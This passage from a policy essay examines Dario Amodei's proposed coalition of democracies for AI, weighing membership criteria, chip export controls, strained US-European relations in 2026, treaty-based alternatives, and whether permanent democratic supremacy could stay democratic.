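The coalition could use an outside rating to decide membership, but who qualified would depend heavily on the rating it chose. Admitting only the countries V-Dem counts as liberal democracies would give it 31 members and exclude the United States. Requiring a rating of Free from Freedom House would admit the United States but exclude India. Either government would be very unlikely to accept its exclusion.

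More likely, the strongest member would decide. When President Biden held a Summit for Democracy in December 2021, his administration left out Hungary and Turkey but invited Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, all of which Freedom House rated Not Free.

The United States has already tried sorting countries by their access to AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced chips more or less freely and limited sales to most other countries. The limited group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. In the same week it announced plans for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without political parties. Amodei worries about large data centers in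 undemocratic countries because their governments could seize them. But his company, Anthropic, took investment in 2025 from the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, another Gulf monarchy, so even the coalition's chief advocate has found it hard to do business only with democracies.

Amodei partly avoids the problem of ratings by setting conditions on how members use AI, including safeguards like those on his June list. It is easier to check whether a country has passed a law than whether it is a democracy. But this test would also exclude the United States for now, since Amodei complains that its government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An autocracy could also pass excellent laws and ignore them, as China does with its constitutional guarantee of free speech.

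Expelling a member would be harder still. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia within three weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia took little of value with it. A country expelled from an AI coalition would keep its chips, its factories and perhaps copies of the models, and could offer them to the other side. Members would be tempted to overlook a lot of undemocratic behaviour, as the United States did with Cold War allies such as Portugal, which was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949.

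The worst case is that the leading member stops being a democracy. The others could hardly expel the country that designs the chips and builds the best models, because they would have spent years making themselves dependent on it.

### Allies in 2026

American relations with Europe were bad at the start of 2026. On January 17 President Trump announced tariffs on eight European members of NATO, to last until the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He dropped the threat four days later, after meeting NATO's secretary general. By then Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told an audience in Davos that the old international order had suffered a "rupture" and that middle powers should work together.

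One of the eight countries was the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The coalition's plan to deny those machines to China depends on the Dutch government.

Washington has also been an unreliable partner in keeping chips from China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei compared the arguments for such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. Allies that lose business by refusing to sell to China will reasonably ask why they should keep refusing if Americans are selling.

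NATO survived the quarrel over Greenland. European governments still want American protection from Russia, and in 2025 nearly all the allies promised to spend much more on defence. But some of that spending is what Layne called "leash-slipping", insurance against the United States withdrawing that protection.

The allies of the 1990s also quarrelled over what to do in Bosnia, and in 1999 the United States put 100 percent tariffs on some European goods in a dispute about bananas. But nobody threatened to take an ally's territory. The Soviet threat had just disappeared, dozens of countries wanted to move closer to Washington, and siding with the United States put little trade at risk because it had no rich rival. Members of a coalition against China would have to give up much more, at a time when they trust its leader less.

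Amodei's language may make this harder. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that describing China as a grave military danger leaves anxious allies with less room to negotiate. He would rather start from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks. His approach makes sense for safety agreements but helps less with export controls, which need a reason to treat China differently from everyone else.

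### Rules for people who didn't write them

Writing for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues the outsiders' case in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of AI but thinks the coalition is the wrong structure for dealing with them. A biological weapon designed with AI would kill people in every country, whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Any system for preventing this needs inspectors where the danger is and rules that people feel some obligation to follow, and a closed coalition would struggle to provide either. Poorer countries, with weak hospitals and cyber defences, are among the most exposed, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as recipients of benefits.

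Ryan would begin a United Nations process on inspecting advanced AI before the next big leap in capability. He would have the most exposed countries help set the standards, and he would give authority over the most dangerous systems to a body that no single coalition controls. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its designers meant it for rivals as well as friends.

Ryan is right that a coalition of democracies cannot inspect Chinese laboratories. But adding another hundred countries would not help unless China was one of them, so inspection depends much more on an agreement between two governments than on broad membership. A broad treaty could also take years to negotiate. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and countries did not begin signing one until 1968. That treaty's legitimacy is less secure than Ryan implies, because it let five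 countries keep their bombs, and Indian officials have called it "nuclear apartheid."

Ryan's objection about fairness is harder to answer. Democracies base their claim to lead on the idea that people should have a say in the rules they live under. If democracies write the world's AI rules alone, they weaken that claim.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Critics of this view raise a more practical objection. They argue that countries followed the United States after 1945 because of things that better AI would not provide, such as aid to Europe and institutions that gave other governments a voice. If Washington relies on its lead in AI instead, force may be the only dependable way left to get what it wants. The critics add that governments often prefer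 independence to wealth, and that dozens refused to join either side in the Cold War. Arena Magazine likewise asks how China "and every other country on Earth" would react to an open plan for lasting American hegemony.

Many of the countries that refused to take sides during the Cold War did well because they could accept money from both the West and the Soviet Union. They had much less room to bargain in the 1990s, when only the West was offering money. Similarly, if the coalition had the only good AI, outsiders might accept its terms without liking them. But as long as China also has AI to offer, they can look for better terms there.

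Amodei answers that nobody has to join and that each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". These terms distinguish the coalition from an empire and from the Soviet bloc, whose members could not leave.

How voluntary membership would be depends on how the coalition treats a harmless country that declines to join. Amodei is inconsistent about this, writing in one place that the coalition would deny chips to "adversaries" and in another to "those outside it". Under the narrower version, a neutral country such as Brazil or Indonesia could stay out and still buy what it needed. Switzerland has stayed out of the European Union on roughly those terms and is richer than nearly all EU members. Under the broader version, a country like Brazil would have to join or fall years behind in AI. If the coalition succeeds in making life outside it "less and less attractive", as he wants,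 countries will have little real choice about joining.

### Should anyone stay on top forever?

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". Citizens accept being ruled by people they voted against because they can replace them later. A permanent upper hand fits badly with this idea, even if democrats hold it.

A defender of the plan could reply that some things in a democracy are meant to be permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, has an "eternity clause" that forbids any amendment abolishing democracy or human dignity. But the clause protects a system in which any party can lose, not a particular party's hold on power. A permanent coalition would be something like an eternity clause if any country could join and new members had real votes, while a permanent American lead would be more like keeping one party in power forever.

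People in other countries, such as Indonesia, have never had a vote on what the United States does. But Chinese citizens, as Amodei says, "have no voice in the actions of their government", so if China led instead, its power over other people would have even less consent behind it.

His best argument for democratic supremacy is that if one country is going to dominate permanently, it should be one whose people can still change its course. An autocracy with powerful AI might be able to watch everyone and crush any revolt, so its people could never get rid of it. If it also dominated the world, nobody outside could help them. Voters in a dominant democracy could still change its policies, share its power or give some of it up.

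This seems right, but it assumes that someone has to dominate, when several powers might instead check one another or agree on limits. Amodei objects that a balance of power would leave people inside the autocracies trapped, which is a serious drawback. The argument also assumes that the dominant democracy will stay democratic, and this assumption becomes less safe the longer its supremacy is supposed to last.

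Suppose the leading country has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming an autocracy, and that powerful AI would make the change permanent. Its chance of still being a democracy would be about 60 percent after 50 years and 13 percent after 200. One percent may be too high for a rich country, since Przeworski and Limongi found that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 fell between 1950 and 1990. But in those democracies, soldiers could refuse orders and governments needed their citizens. For supremacy to be both eternal and democratic, the yearly risk would have to fall almost to zero, and AI could easily raise it by weakening those checks.

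The coalition would be more likely to stay democratic if it had several members that could each defend themselves with their own AI. If three countries each had an independent 40 percent chance of becoming autocracies within 50 years, the chance that all three would do so is about 6 percent. The real risk would be higher, because democracies copy one another's mistakes and face many of the same pressures, but three would still be much safer than one. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, however, every company at the AI frontier is American.
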